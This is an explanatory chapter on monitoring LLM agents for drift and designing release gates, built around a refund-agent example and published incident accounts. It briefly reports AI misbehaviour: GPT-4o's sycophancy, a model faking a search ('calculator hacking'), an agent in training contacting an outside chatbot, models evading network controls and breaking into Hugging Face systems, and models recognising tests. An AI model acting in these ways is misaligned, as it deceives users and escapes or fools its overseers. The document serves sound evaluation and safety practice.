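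Comparing averages on the frozen set isn't enough, because a judge that starts to fail ten good runs and pass ten bad ones will have the same pass rate as before. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) replaced three open-weight judges with their successors and had them score research proposals. The new Qwen judge was more lenient, contrary to the common belief that newer judges are stricter. The new Mistral judge gave the same score to 93% of the proposals but still wrote a specific justification for each one. As a result, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

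Zhang and Yang recommend an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new judge scores anything important. If its scores have only shifted, the operator can adjust for that. If the ranking has changed, the operator has to rescore the old items. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, the new judge shouldn't be used. The audit traces should resemble live ones. The new Gemma judge looked clearly stricter on a set that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, but much less so on a broader sample.

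A frozen set of traces can't reveal every problem with a judge. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose its agreement with people when requests change, and the old traces contain none of the new requests. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that has people label about 300 fresh outputs every week, with extra weight on new catalog items. The team checks whether the judge stays within the range of disagreement among its human raters, and did so weekly during a large online test.

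### Judging live runs without a known answer

Engineers know the correct result of every task in the test suite, but not of live requests, so they have to rely on indirect signals to detect drift.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened tickets and reversed refunds | Days or weeks later | Customers who give up, and those who wrongly received money |
| Complaints | Hours or days later | Minor faults, and faults that customers don't notice |
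| A judged sample of traces | Within a day | Rare errors, and errors that the judge can't see |
| Counts of steps, errors and tokens | Within minutes | Wrong results from runs that look normal |

Reopened tickets and reversed refunds are the closest measures of whether a run actually succeeded, but they always make recent runs look better than they are. If customers eventually reopen 10% of tickets but only 2% on the first day, yesterday's runs will appear to have a fifth as many reopened tickets as last month's. Engineers should therefore compare runs after the same waiting time, say 14 days, although this means they learn of any problem two weeks late. Even then, reopened tickets will miss most refunds that customers weren't owed, because customers rarely report them.

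User feedback can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. However, Anthropic describes it as sparse, self-selected and biased towards severe problems, and notes that users rarely explain what went wrong.

A judged sample covers ordinary runs that nobody complained about, but engineers have to correct for the judge's errors, as the section on scanners and language-model judges explains. The sample can also miss rare errors. If the agent pays the wrong person once in 2,000 runs, a daily sample of 200 will contain such a payment only about once every ten days. It's better to check every run for errors that a program can find, such as a refund email without a refund.

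Counts are quick to collect and cover every run, but they show only that the agent is behaving differently. Across the harness releases that Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested, the average number of tool calls ranged from 6.9 to 14.3, but the success rate had no significant trend. Patch rates were also a poor guide to success, since the agent produced a patch in 52% to 94% of tasks but a correct one in only 23% to 39%. A failed run can also have normal counts, as the kettle run did.

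### Control charts for small falls

Suppose the engineers grade 200 live runs a day, and the usual success rate is 88%. A control chart plots the daily rate between two limits and raises an alarm when it crosses one of them. Engineers usually set the limits three standard errors from the normal rate:

3 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 200) = 6.9 percentage points

The chart therefore raises an alarm when the day's rate is below 81.1% or above 94.9%. If the true rate falls to 84%, the chance of an alarm on any one day is about 14%, so it takes a week on average to notice the fall. A fall of two points takes about a month.

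A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is faster because it adds up small shortfalls from one day to the next:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 86 − today's success rate)

The value 86% is halfway between the normal rate of 88% and the 84% rate that the engineers want to detect. The total rises over a run of slightly bad days and falls back towards zero on good days. In this example, the true rate falls to 84% after day 1, and the alarm goes off when the total exceeds 6.

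| Day | Success rate | Outside the daily limits? | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | No | 0 |
| 2 | 85% | No | 1 |
| 3 | 83% | No | 4 |
| 4 | 86% | No | 4 |
| 5 | 82% | No | 8 (alarm) |

With these settings, the CUSUM takes about four days on average to detect a four-point fall and two weeks to detect a two-point fall. It raises a false alarm about once a year, roughly as often as the lower limit of the daily chart. The engineers can use both charts, since a sudden collapse will cross the daily limit at once.

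These figures assume independent runs and correct verdicts. A weak judge makes a fall harder to detect. With the judge from the earlier example, a true fall of four points would appear as a fall of only 2.2 points. A fall on the chart could also come from harder requests rather than a worse agent, so the engineers should plot the success rate weighted by the old request shares next to the raw rate.

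### Six faults at one provider

The best-documented cases of drift are in two detailed accounts of quality problems that Anthropic has published. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, when infrastructure faults affected several Claude models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026, when changes to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made it worse. The 2026 changes were deliberate, so they were regressions for Anthropic but drift for a customer who had built a product on Claude Code and changed nothing.

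| Start | What happened | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | From 4 September |
| 25 August 2025 | Anthropic misconfigured some servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers; obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| 25–26 August 2025 | New code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug | The most likely token sometimes dropped out | 4 and 12 September |
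| 4 March 2026 | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found the agent less intelligent | 7 April |
| 26 March 2026 | A bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn after a session had been idle for an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices | 10 April |
| 16 April 2026 | A new instruction limited the length of messages | Worse code | 20 April |

In 2025, the routing fault at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. If a fault like this cut the shop's success rate from 88% to 44% on the affected requests, the overall rate would fall by about 0.4 points, far too little for either chart to detect quickly. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers, and two days later, in the worst hour, the fault affected 16% of requests. At that level, the shop's overall rate would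 fall by seven points. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Staff saw more complaints online but couldn't connect them to particular changes, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marks the problem as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve customers, which matters because a test on separate servers can't detect a routing fault.

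The 2026 faults also got past Anthropic's tests. The bug that deleted reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and the company took more than a week to find the cause. The instruction on message length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop showed up only in a broader set of evaluations run after the complaints. A suite in which every run starts fresh and finishes within minutes would also miss a bug that appears only after a long idle period, so the shop should include some tasks in which the customer replies two hours later.

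Users noticed problems with the tool long before they got an explanation. According to Fortune (2026), some canceled their subscriptions, and a senior AI executive at AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks."

In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the user benvanik (2026) tried to measure the decline by having Claude analyze stored traces from 6,852 Claude Code sessions. The number of files the agent read per edit fell from 6.6 in early February to 2.0 in mid-March, and the share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%. The report attributes these changes to the model reasoning less. The model's reasoning had also disappeared from the stored traces. bcherny, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied that the reasoning was only hidden and that hiding it didn't affect how much the model reasoned. But he confirmed that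 in February Anthropic had changed how the model decides how long to reason, and that in early March it had lowered the default effort.

The traces are good evidence that the agent behaved differently, but weak evidence of why. Over the same period, the user went from running one to three sessions at a time to running more than five, spread over ten projects. The baseline was also unstable, since the number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 to 6.3 between the last week of January and the first week of February, within what the report calls the good period. Saving 20 tasks in January and rerunning them in March with the same settings could have shown whether the agent had changed or only the user's work had.

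## Designing the evaluation gate before promotion

A gate is a rule for deciding from evaluation results whether to promote a version, meaning move it to the next stage of use. Anthropic had tested Claude Code before the faults of spring 2026 reached customers, but customers still noticed them first. A stricter gate lets through fewer bad versions but holds back more good ones, so engineers need to know how often each mistake will happen.

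### Seven stages for the refund agent

The table shows a gate for the shop, and all its numbers are invented. The stages that need the fewest resources come first, so most bad versions fail before they reach the more demanding ones.

| Stage | Evidence | Passes if | Who decides | If undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick checks, on every change | 50 regression tasks, one run each | No task fails twice in a row | Software | Repeat any run lost to an outage |
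| Full suite | 200 tasks, or 545 if needed, five runs each by the old and new versions | The data rule out a drop of more than 3 points | Software | Use the larger set; if that settles nothing, keep the old version |
| Trace review | 30 random traces, plus every task that got much worse | Each loss has an explanation, and no new serious fault appears | Two engineers who didn't write the change | The head of customer support rules |
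| Replay | 3,000 recent requests, with copies of the tools | People accept the decisions that differ from the old version's | Head of customer support | Replay more requests |
| Canary | 5% of customers for two weeks | No alarm | Software can stop it; the head of customer support can extend it | Two more weeks, once, then withdraw |
| Full release | 25% of customers for three days, then everyone | No alarm | Head of customer support | Stay at 25% |
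| Rollback | Any alarm after release | – | The engineer on duty | Roll back first, investigate afterwards |

At every stage, a single unauthorized refund stops the version. A refund is unauthorized if it is issued without a successful identity check, or if it is above $100 and no person approved it.

### Quick checks and false alarms

Ordinary software tests check that the agent's code runs. *Use your eval as a CI gate with Agents CLI* (eliasecchig, 2026) points out that a one-line change to an agent's instructions can make its answers worse while all those tests still pass. The shop therefore runs 50 tasks from its regression suite on every change, at a cost of about $12.

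If the gate requires all 50 tasks to pass, and the agent passes each one 99% of the time, independently, the gate will block an unchanged version 39% of the time (1 − 0.99^50). Engineers who see that many meaningless blocks will learn to rerun the check until it passes.

Allowing two failures reduces false blocks to 1.4%, but a change that completely breaks one task would get through about nine times in ten. It's better to repeat each failed task once and block the change only if the task fails again. An unchanged version fails some task twice in only 0.5% of checks, and a task that the agent can no longer do always fails twice. The rule often misses partial damage, because a task whose success rate drops from 99% to 50% fails twice only a quarter of the time. The full suite has to find that damage. Engineers should use the repeats only to decide whether a change goes ahead, not to calculate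 a success rate. An unauthorized payment still counts even if the repeat is clean.

### The full suite

The full suite uses the non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points and two planned looks at the data. This stage blocks almost one in five new versions that are as good as the current one. Running both versions costs about $480 for the first look and another $830 for the second.

Engineers tend to add conditions to the gate over time, such as limits on speed, length and tone. If 20 independent metrics each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Metrics from the same runs are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. Setting each metric's false-alarm rate at 0.25% brings the overall chance back to about 5%, but a decline in any metric then has to be almost 50% larger for the test to detect it equally often. Requiring proof of no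 serious loss on every metric rejects good versions even more often. If a good version has an 80% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has about a 1% chance of passing them all.

The shop therefore applies a formal test only to the success rate. It uses the other metrics to choose traces for the next stage, where two engineers read them without knowing which version produced each one. Anthropic also doesn't take evaluation scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

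### Replaying recorded requests

The next stage gives the new version real requests without letting it act on them. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They randomly sampled recent chat conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next reply. Graders counted each type of misbehavior in the replies, and the team used the counts to forecast the live model's behavior.

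The researchers checked the method against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. They looked at types of misbehavior whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. For the types where they could compare methods, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54%, close to chance, for OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts.

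Predicting the size of a change was harder. For GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the live rate was 35.2, so a gate with a limit of 10 would have passed the model. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and have since fixed what they believe was the main one.

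Replay is harder for agents because their tools depend on the outside world. An unreleased agent can't use the live tools, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools. The imitator could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only network services. Another model then compared a real and an imitated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It picked the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator had none of these aids, the figure was 11.6%.

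The shop has only a few tools, so it can use a copy of the order database and a version of `issue_refund` that records payments without making them. When the engineers remove personal details, they should replace each postcode with the same substitute everywhere, or every identity check will fail. They also need to start each replay from the customer's first message. If a replay starts after the old version has asked for the postcode, nobody can tell whether the new version would have asked. A simulated customer can answer from the recorded details. Recorded requests have no answer key, so people mainly read the cases where the two versions made different decisions.

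### What 3,000 clean runs prove

If none of the 3,000 replayed requests leads to an unauthorized payment, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is 3 divided by 3,000, or 0.1%. At 500 requests a day, that could still mean one unauthorized payment every two days. An agent that makes an unauthorized payment in one of every 2,000 runs has a 22% chance of completing the replay without making one.

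The shop would need about 550,000 clean runs, costing more than $130,000, to show that the rate is below one payment a year. The calculation also assumes that the requests are unrelated, so 3,000 runs of the same 200 tasks would be much weaker evidence. Williams and colleagues describe the same limit on a larger scale, where a simulation of one million conversations will probably not include a disaster that occurs once in 10 million.

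Testing alone can't make such events rare enough. The shop can make `issue_refund` block any payment unless `verify_identity` has returned "match" for that order, and block any total above $100 without a person's approval. An ordinary software test can check both rules in seconds. The gate should still count blocked attempts, because an agent that often attempts forbidden payments depends on a single piece of code to stop it.

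### A small share of live traffic

A canary release sends a small share of live traffic to the new version while the old one handles the rest. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) describes a Datadog feature that compares agent versions on production traffic instead of relying only on prepared datasets. The shop should randomly assign each customer, rather than each request, to a version, so that someone who writes twice gets the same one. It should also compare the two groups over the same days, so that a change in what customers ask for affects both.

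A canary that sends 5% of 500 daily requests to the new version gives it 25 a day and 350 in two weeks. A fault that affects 10% of requests has a 93% chance of occurring on the first day, and one that affects 1% has a 97% chance of occurring within the two weeks. But the engineers would need almost three weeks of data for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 88% to 84%. Anthropic also says that live comparisons take days or weeks to reach significance. If a ticket from the second week is reopened, that will often happen after the canary has ended.

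A canary this small is therefore mainly useful for finding faults that don't appear in the sandbox, such as a payment service that now requires confirmation. It also limits the damage a faulty version can do. If the new version refunds the wrong amount in one request out of ten, the canary makes two or three such mistakes a day, whereas a full release would make 50.

### Going back

To roll back, the shop returns all traffic to the previous version, so it must have kept that version's model, prompt, harness and tools. Microsoft's *Global enterprise multi-agent systems in production* (October 2026) recommends pinning the version that serves customers before creating a candidate, then testing the exact candidate that will replace it. If someone edits the prompt after the full suite has run, the results no longer apply to the agent being released.

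Detecting a fault quickly doesn't help much if nobody acts on it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, describes a September 2026 incident in which an agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the job. It now has a central switch that stops the model's output within 35 seconds of an order. At the shop, the engineer on duty can roll back without asking anyone, and the team should practice doing it.

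A rollback doesn't undo refunds already paid or emails already sent, and the old version may read notes that the new one saved to memory. The shop should record which version issued each refund and keep a copy of the memory from before the release. If the old version has the same fault, rolling back won't help, so the engineer should turn off `issue_refund` and send refund requests to staff.

### What the shop may trade

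Cost and ordinary quality can offset each other, which is how the shop arrived at its 3-point margin. The shop might reasonably accept a version that saves 18 cents a run but fails on two more requests in every hundred, because at $6 a failure it would still be $30 a day better off.

By the same arithmetic, the shop would also accept an agent that paid two $38 refunds to impostors each day, because saving 18 cents on each of 500 requests comes to $90 a day. But paying impostors attracts more of them, and a customer whose refund went to a stranger loses trust in the shop, which is worth more than the $38. These losses are hard to estimate and could be very large, so the shop leaves unauthorized payments out of the calculation and blocks any release that makes one. It should treat revealing one customer's data to another the same way, but not tone, speed or the number of steps.

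A blocking condition should be narrow enough for a program or a careful reader to check. If the shop blocked every version that was ever "unhelpful", it would never release anything, and the engineers would get used to making exceptions.

### Fixed thresholds and hidden tasks

As with the margin, the shop writes down every threshold before the test so that nobody can argue afterwards that −3.3 is close enough to −3. It can change a threshold that turns out to be wrong, but the change should apply to the next version. If the engineers find a broken task during the test, they should correct it and regrade both versions.

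The engineers also hold back some tasks, because they write prompts while looking at the others. Suppose they try 20 equally good prompts and keep the one with the highest score. If the scores vary by chance with a standard error of 1.5 points, the winner will look about 2.8 points better than it is, which is nearly the whole margin. To guard against this, a colleague keeps 100 tasks that the prompt writers never see and reports only whether the version passed. If a version gains 8 points on the visible tasks and nothing on the hidden ones, the gain probably comes from fitting the prompt to the visible tasks. The engineers still learn a little about the hidden tasks from each reported result, so the colleague should replace them periodically.

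Automatic tuning makes this precaution more important because software can try many more versions than a person can. Microsoft's agent platform, Foundry, has an optimizer that proposes and ranks changes to an agent's instructions, skills and model, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026). An operator who uses such a tool should also deny it access to the hidden tasks.

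### Recording an override

An override promotes a version that missed a threshold. Sometimes that's the right decision, for example when the old version has a fault that customers meet every day. The record might look like this:

```yaml
override: version 3.8, 24 November 2026
missed: full suite, lower bound -3.3 against a limit of -3.0
requested by: the engineer who wrote the change
decided by: head of customer support
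reason: version 3.7 emails customers the wrong returns address
accepted risk: up to about 17 more failed requests a day
safeguard: an engineer reads 20 traces every day
expires: 8 December, unless a new full test passes
result: (to fill in on 8 December)
```

The "accepted risk" line restates the lower bound of −3.3 points in terms that the head of customer support can judge. The last line lets the shop learn from its exceptions. If most overrides turn out well, the threshold may be too strict. If the shop overrides half of all blocks, the gate is only advisory. Someone outside the team should decide whether to override a blocking condition, and this shop should allow no exceptions for unauthorized payments.

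OpenAI separates the people who advise from those who decide. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for the company's most capable models, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The shop also needs to let a reviewer hold back a version that has met every threshold.

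### A release that passed on good metrics

That kind of override could have prevented a failure at OpenAI in April 2025, when the company released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the chat model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's reviews.

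OpenAI's tests of skills and behavior generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and no evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the test results and launched the model because users had responded well.

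The rollout started on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The favorable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. One of the changes had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the A/B test also used ratings as one of its measures. A model that had learned to please users would score well on both the reward and the test's ratings. OpenAI also believes that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to cause the problem. A gate that tests each change separately can miss this, so the shop runs its full suite on the complete candidate.

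Afterwards, OpenAI made problems such as deception, unreliability and personality grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process. But one case can't show how often testers' doubts are justified, and a rule that let any vague doubt stop a release would stop many good ones. The shop's reviewers should be able to pause a version for a few days while they turn their impression into a specific question they can check against more traces, such as whether the agent now agrees with customers who misstate the refund policy.

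### Staged reviews and safety cases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a more elaborate system. According to 日本時事新聞, a model passes through research, internal use and public release, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Before employees can use the model in their daily work, OpenAI tests how well it behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying recorded work from its coding agent. Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and reviews the alerts from internal use. Outsiders also test the most capable models.

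The system responds to an incident in July 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. No release gate could have prevented this, because it happened during a test and the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. An operator therefore needs conditions for starting a risky test as well as for promoting a version afterwards. For the shop, this means confirming before the first run that the sandbox can't reach the live payment service.

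OpenAI also wants to move towards safety cases, which other safety-critical industries use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risk. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

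A safety case can reveal gaps that a list of thresholds misses. If the shop claims that no impostor can get a refund, it has to explain why each route to a payment is closed. The tool's refusals cover payments through `issue_refund`, but someone might then ask whether the agent could have a replacement kettle sent to a new address, a case that none of the shop's thresholds cover.

OpenAI's reviews sometimes stop a model. On 29 September, Smith (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* that the company had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

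### Gates in developer tools

Small teams can now get a basic gate with their development tools. Google's Agents CLI, a command-line program for building agents, added one in version 1.13.0. The developer sets a minimum mean score for each metric, such as 4 out of 5. As eliasecchig explains, a change that scores below a minimum fails the automatic code checks, which the team can set to block the merge.

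A mean score can hide a rare but serious failure. If 49 of 50 cases score 5 and one scores 1, the mean is 4.92, even if the low score is for a refund to an impostor. The shop can solve this within the same tool by giving unauthorized payments their own metric and setting its threshold at the top of the scale, so that one bad case fails the check. Using a mean without an error margin also means that chance can decide whether an agent passes. An agent whose true average is exactly 4 will pass a threshold of 4 about half the time.

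In November 2026, Microsoft described a longer loop for Foundry that connects live traces, the optimizer, regression tests and automated release steps to control how updates reach customers. InfoQ adds that experts' annotations feed into the process and that the optimizer is still in preview. Such tools connect these steps, but the operator still has to decide which failures block a release and how large a drop in performance is acceptable.

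### Agents that recognize tests

A gate also depends on the agent behaving in tests as it does with customers. To measure how easily a model can tell the two apart, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of records from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. It mostly cited obvious signs in its reasoning, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

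GPT-5.2 was answering a direct question there, so the result shows what it could detect rather than what it noticed while working. But the researchers also searched its reasoning during the runs for thoughts about how it was being overseen. They found them in 62% to 76% of runs in tests of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) and in 0.12% of real conversations. GPT-5.2 is now an old model, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated.

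Recognizing a test matters only if it changes what the agent does, for example if the agent checks postcodes in the sandbox but skips the check for real customers. The shop's sandbox contains many clues that it is a test, such as a date that is always 10 November and customers who all write in tidy sentences. Replaying real requests removes many of these clues. In the OpenAI study, all three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real conversations. The canary removes more clues because its customers are real, so a large difference between sandbox and canary in how often the agent checks identities would be a warning sign. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) likewise combines fixed tests with monitoring, simulated deployment and adversarial audits.

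A suite can also stop matching what customers ask. If gift-card refunds grow from 1% to 15% of requests and the suite contains none, a version can pass every stage before the replay and still fail about one customer in seven. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of misbehavior often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models. They suggest replaying the most recent conversations, although changes to the models' instructions complicate that finding.

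### The case against heavy gates

For the shop, the full gate takes about three weeks and can cost $2,000 in model fees, before staff time. If the new version would prevent ten failures a day, the three-week delay costs roughly another $1,260. Without the gate, a version that was four points worse would cause 20 extra failures a day, costing $120. The running-total chart from the section on drift would show the drop in about four days, after a loss of $480. On these numbers, the gate costs more than the ordinary mistake it prevents.

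Slow gates also encourage engineers to put many changes into each release, which makes faults harder to trace and the changes more likely to interact. And a version that has passed seven stages may get less scrutiny than it needs. Anthropic warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they don't match real use.

The cost argument is sound for small losses of quality at a small shop, but it fails for severe errors and weakens as traffic grows. At 50,000 requests a day, the same four-point drop costs $12,000 a day, while the test costs the same as before. The shop could therefore run only the quick checks, the first 200 tasks and a canary for most changes, and keep the full gate for a new model, a new tool or a change to the refund rules.

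Engineers can misjudge which changes are minor. After the GPT-4o release, OpenAI concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Anthropic's instruction to keep messages short made Claude Code write worse code. The shop can use the short path for minor changes mainly because the payment tool enforces its own limits on every version. If the agent could pay out any amount, even a wording change would need the full gate.

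Supporters of thorough testing also reply that it saves time later. According to Anthropic, when a better model comes out, teams without evaluations face weeks of testing, while teams with them can upgrade in days. Anthropic sells such models and gives no figures, but the reasoning is plausible because a team can reuse its tasks and graders for every release.

The shop can deal with false confidence by testing the gate itself. A few times a year, an engineer can submit an unchanged version and several with known faults, such as one that never confirms its refunds and one without the postcode rule, and record which ones pass. If the version that never confirms its refunds passes, the shop should repair the gate before promoting anything else. The engineers can also write down a forecast before each release, such as "between 10% and 14% of requests will fail", and compare it with the result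 a month later, as Williams and colleagues do for their models.
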